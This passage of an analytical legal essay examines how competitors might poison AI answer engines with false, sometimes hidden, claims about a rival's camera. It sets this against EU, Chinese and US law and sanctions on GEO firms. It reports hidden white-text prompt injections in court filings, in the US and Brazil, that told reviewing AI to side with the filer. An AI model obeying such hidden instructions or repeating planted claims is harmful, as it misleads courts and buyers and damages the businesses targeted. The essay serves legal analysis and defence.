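Birch's best argument in the EU is Directive 2006/114/EC, on misleading and comparative advertising, which member states apply through their own laws. Under Article 4, Alder may name the Birch in an objective comparison of relevant features that buyers can verify, but may not mislead buyers or denigrate the Birch. An accurate comparison isn't denigration just because it makes the Birch look worse.

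Victims have to prove less under the directive than under US trade libel law. Under Article 5, courts must be able to stop unlawful advertising without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. Under Article 7, they can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims, so Alder might have to produce evidence that a battery burned, instead of Birch having to prove that none ever did.

Directive 2005/29/EC, on unfair commercial practices, protects consumers by forbidding false information that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise take. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes submitting or commissioning false reviews "in order to promote products". An invented complaint about the Birch fits that wording less well than invented praise for Alder, although Alder's aim in both cases is presumably to sell its own cameras. The general ban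 on misleading practices would probably cover the complaint anyway.

### The fire warning in China

China revised its Anti-Unfair Competition Law in June 2025. The new version took effect on 15 October, according to China IP Law Update's *China's National People's Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). Article 9 covers false or misleading claims a business makes about its own goods. The fire warning falls under Article 12, on commercial defamation, which forbids businesses from inventing or spreading false or misleading information that damages another business's reputation.

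*Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) compares the old and new texts. The article on defamation used to protect only competitors. It now protects any other business and also applies to anyone who instructs someone else to spread false or misleading information, so Alder couldn't avoid it by hiring an agency. Because misleading information is enough, Alder might break the law with a true story about one faulty Birch charger if it presented the fault as typical.

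Article 13 covers some of the attacks that make a rival look like a cheat. 钟 and 易 explain in *中国修改反不正当竞争法，2025 年 10 月 15 日起施行* that businesses may not abuse platform rules to direct fake transactions, fake reviews or malicious returns at other businesses. The reviews don't have to be negative, so the article seems to cover fake praise that Alder planted to get Birch suspended.

The revised law can also apply to conduct abroad. China's market regulator, 市场监管总局 (2026), issued a notice on enforcing the law. It plans to explore action against false advertising and commercial defamation committed overseas that disrupt competition in China, according to GMT8 Press' *State Administration for Market Regulation* (2026).

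### Fines for GEO companies

The confirmed penalties in China so far concern self-promotion. In June 2026, the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined the GEO company Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. 杨 (2026), in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*, reports that officers found six award plaques on its office wall, from organisations with no legal registration. The company had bought them for 2,400 yuan.

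Baifu had also claimed a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. It had adapted these figures from competitors' advertising and published them through media agents to raise its position in AI answers. It accepted the penalty and said no client had suffered harm.

IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* describes the second case, in which a small GEO provider in Shenzhen used software to find out what AI models tend to cite, then posted invented industry ratings on several social platforms. The regulator fined it 50,000 yuan for false publicity under Article 9. The reports on the two cases do not mention an attack on a rival.

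These fines may not deter a busy agency. Sing Tao Headline's *AI植入广告* (2026) reports that a monthly package costs around 1,000 yuan and that one provider in Jiangsu told reporters it signs 20 to 30 brands a day. If each new client bought one month, a 50,000-yuan fine would equal about two days of sales.

The regulator can also penalise companies that supply the tools. In February 2026, it published the case of a Shanghai company fined 200,000 yuan for providing loan brokers with AI calling software for false advertising, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 200’000 fine against Shanghai Qiaopin*. The case didn't involve answer engines, but it suggests that a GEO agency can't excuse itself by saying it only provided technology.

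Official guidance from June 2026 also limits invented rankings. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption for claims such as "best" or "number one in sales" no longer applies if the claim covers an area smaller than a province or a category narrower than those in official industry classifications. For example, Alder couldn't advertise itself as the leader in "light winter cameras for beginners", a category it had invented.

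The law is less clear about when GEO counts as advertising. A lawyer told the reporter 陈 in March that Chinese law did not explicitly settle the question, and compared the situation to the early years of paid search. China began to treat paid search results as advertising only after the death of Wei Zexi, a student with cancer who had spent almost 200,000 yuan at a hospital he found near the top of Baidu's results.

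Johnson (2026) reports in *Regulating AI Marketing In China* that most authorities and commentators think existing laws already cover practices like generative engine optimization (GEO). A regulator can punish an invented rating without deciding whether every article written for an AI model is an advertisement.

The Chinese advertising industry also published a voluntary five-part GEO standard in September. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* describes its rules on how to measure results, what a contract may promise and where manipulation begins. The article suggests that the industry wanted to influence the definition of compliance before the government set a stricter one.

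### When only a machine reads the warning

If Alder hides the fire warning in white text, no buyer reads it on the page, so Alder could argue that it never made a statement to consumers.

Birch has a good reply under EU law. In *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology v Visys* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company was advertising when it put the names of a rival's products in its website's metatags, which are keywords in the code that search engines read and visitors don't see. The directive covers representations in any form, including indirect ones that can influence consumers through a search engine. This reasoning seems to fit a hidden warning at least as well, although the case didn't involve a false claim or a language model.

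In the United States, the outcome may depend on whether the model repeats Alder's false claim or just omits the Birch. If it tells buyers that the Birch can catch fire, Birch can argue that Alder used the engine to deliver the false claim to them. If it omits the Birch, buyers see no false statement about it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court required an injury that flows from the deception of consumers. It isn't clear that consumers who read an accurate but incomplete answer have been deceived in this sense, so omission may be the hardest form of demotion to challenge.

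The best-known US case of hidden white text doesn't settle this. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026, he filed a motion with instructions in tiny white text for any AI model reviewing it to agree with him and help reverse a clerk's decision, according to the court's description in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*.

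404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that a person noticed the text and that the court doesn't use AI to process documents. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a SpongeBob clip. Judge Walter Spader sanctioned him in a decision that JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* dates to 6 August. Elliott must now file on paper, according to the order as quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

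The case concerned abuse of a court's procedure. It didn't involve a consumer, an answer engine or a competing business, and no model acted on the text. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, the judge compared the text to an improper private communication with the court because the other side couldn't see it or respond. Birch would have a similar complaint about a hidden warning, but it couldn't rely on a judge's power over documents filed in court.

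According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a court in Brazil fined two lawyers for using white text in a petition to tell the court's AI to review the petition without challenging it. Both courts punished an attempt to manipulate a model, although neither had evidence that the attempt had changed a result.

### Who is liable when the model repeats it

Alder remains the obvious defendant. In US defamation law, the person who first makes a false statement can be liable for repetition that they intended or should have expected. Someone who writes a warning for answer engines intends them to repeat it. Birch would ask a court to apply the same principle to trade libel.

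Birch might also sue the engine's operator. A court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI answers, according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. The court reasoned that the answers combined material from several websites into new statements. Google says it will appeal. The reasoning applies less clearly if an engine accurately quotes Alder's warning and names Alder as the source.

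German media regulators have also classified AI answers as the provider's own content, so in their view Google can't use the EU exemption from liability for distributing other people's material. They accuse Google of discriminating against other publishers by placing its own answers above their links.

US law is less settled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for content that others provide, but it is unclear whether this covers answers written by a model. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had made up about him. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and the court found no fault by OpenAI and no damage to the host. A company's claim over a warning about its battery would be stronger if a buyer had believed the warning.

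Strict liability for engines could hurt honest businesses. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. In the share model, those businesses would lose their places to "no recommendation" and to better-known rivals.

In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), Chinese competition-law scholars 陈兵 and 朱家熠 propose dividing responsibility according to control, benefit, foreseeability and fault. A client who orders false claims or knowingly tolerates them would bear the main responsibility, and an agency that knowingly helps could also be liable. The engine's operator would be neither automatically liable for whatever it cites nor automatically exempt. This seems fairer than holding one party responsible for everything, but Birch might have to investigate several companies to find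 out who knew what.

### Proving that the page cost Birch sales

To claim damages, Birch has to connect Alder's page to lost sales. A rough estimate is

$$\text{lost sales} = N \times r \times d \times b .$$

$N$ is the number of buyers who asked, $r$ is the share of answers for which the engine read Alder's page, $d$ is the resulting fall in the Birch's recommendation rate, and $b$ is the share of people who buy a camera when the engine recommends it. If $N$ is 10,000, $r$ is 30%, $d$ is 20 percentage points and $b$ is 5%, the Birch lost 30 sales.

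Birch can measure $d$ by asking a model the same question with and without the warning in its context. Suppose the model recommends the Birch in 80 of 200 answers with the warning and 120 of 200 without it. That is a fall of 20 percentage points, though allowing for chance, the true fall is probably between 10 and 30. But $r$ depends on what the engine retrieved for real buyers, and only its operator has those records. If $r$ could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the estimate ranges from 5 to 75 lost sales, and any uncertainty about $N$ and $b$ would widen that range.

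This test also has to use the engine as it was when the buyers asked. By the time a court hears the case, the operator may have replaced the model and Alder may have deleted the page. Birch should therefore save the page and the engine's answers to repeated queries as soon as it notices the warning.

陈兵 and 朱家熠 similarly recommend combining repeated tests over time with unusual citation records and the agency's own publishing logs. They argue that a regulator would need such evidence to show that someone had disrupted the engine's operation, but not to punish an invented ranking as false publicity. An engine that cites a false claim hasn't necessarily been disrupted in the legal sense. IT之家 reports that the Beijing regulator believed Baifu had interfered with AI search products, which suggests that the regulator reads disruption more broadly.

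### Labels on answers and outside audits

Courts and regulators mostly act after buyers have seen an answer. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, an anonymous 2026 submission to ICML, proposes labelling commercial influence in the answer itself. An engine would show a label when a page in its context or citations carries a clear sign of payment, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag in its code. Under the proposal, regulators would also require operators to describe in general terms how they select sources. Users would get a panel explaining the choice of sources and a button to see alternative evidence.

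Outside auditors, who wouldn't need access to the models, would put a fixed set of questions to several engines every day for two weeks, then weekly. They would record which brands and websites appear, how prominently and for how long. They would also make small changes to the retrieved pages to test how much the answers depend on them.

Engines already cite their sources, which is one objection to the proposal. According to the proposal, though, citations don't show which pages the engine considered and left out. In Nestaas and colleagues' test, the page that silenced other publishers was usually one that the engine had left out.

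Critics can also argue that labels will often be wrong and will make readers distrust accurate information just because someone paid for it. The proposal therefore limits labels to clear signals and suggests testing them on users first. But an agency that hides its clients won't add a sponsorship tag. If only three of the ten paid articles behind an answer carry a tag, the label exposes the three honest advertisers, and readers may take the other seven for independent. An industry expert quoted by Sing Tao Headline wants a mandatory label for any answer affected by payment or abnormal source material. That would cover more cases, but engines would first have to detect the hidden payments.

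Better technical defences, which some may prefer to new rules, can remove false or malicious text. But as the proposal points out, commercial influence often works through accurate text that breaks no policy. If Alder paid for a truthful article about its battery, removing false text wouldn't disclose that payment to buyers.

Daily audits would partly answer the last objection, that outsiders can't reliably study proprietary systems that change all the time, because they would at least record the changes. They could also help Birch more than labels would, since a planted accusation carries no sponsorship tag. If Birch's recommendation rate fell on several engines in the week after the fire warning appeared, the audits would show when. Birch would still have to rule out a model update or a bad review in the same week. The publishing records that 陈兵 and 朱家熠 want agencies to keep would help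 with that, if the agency kept them honestly.
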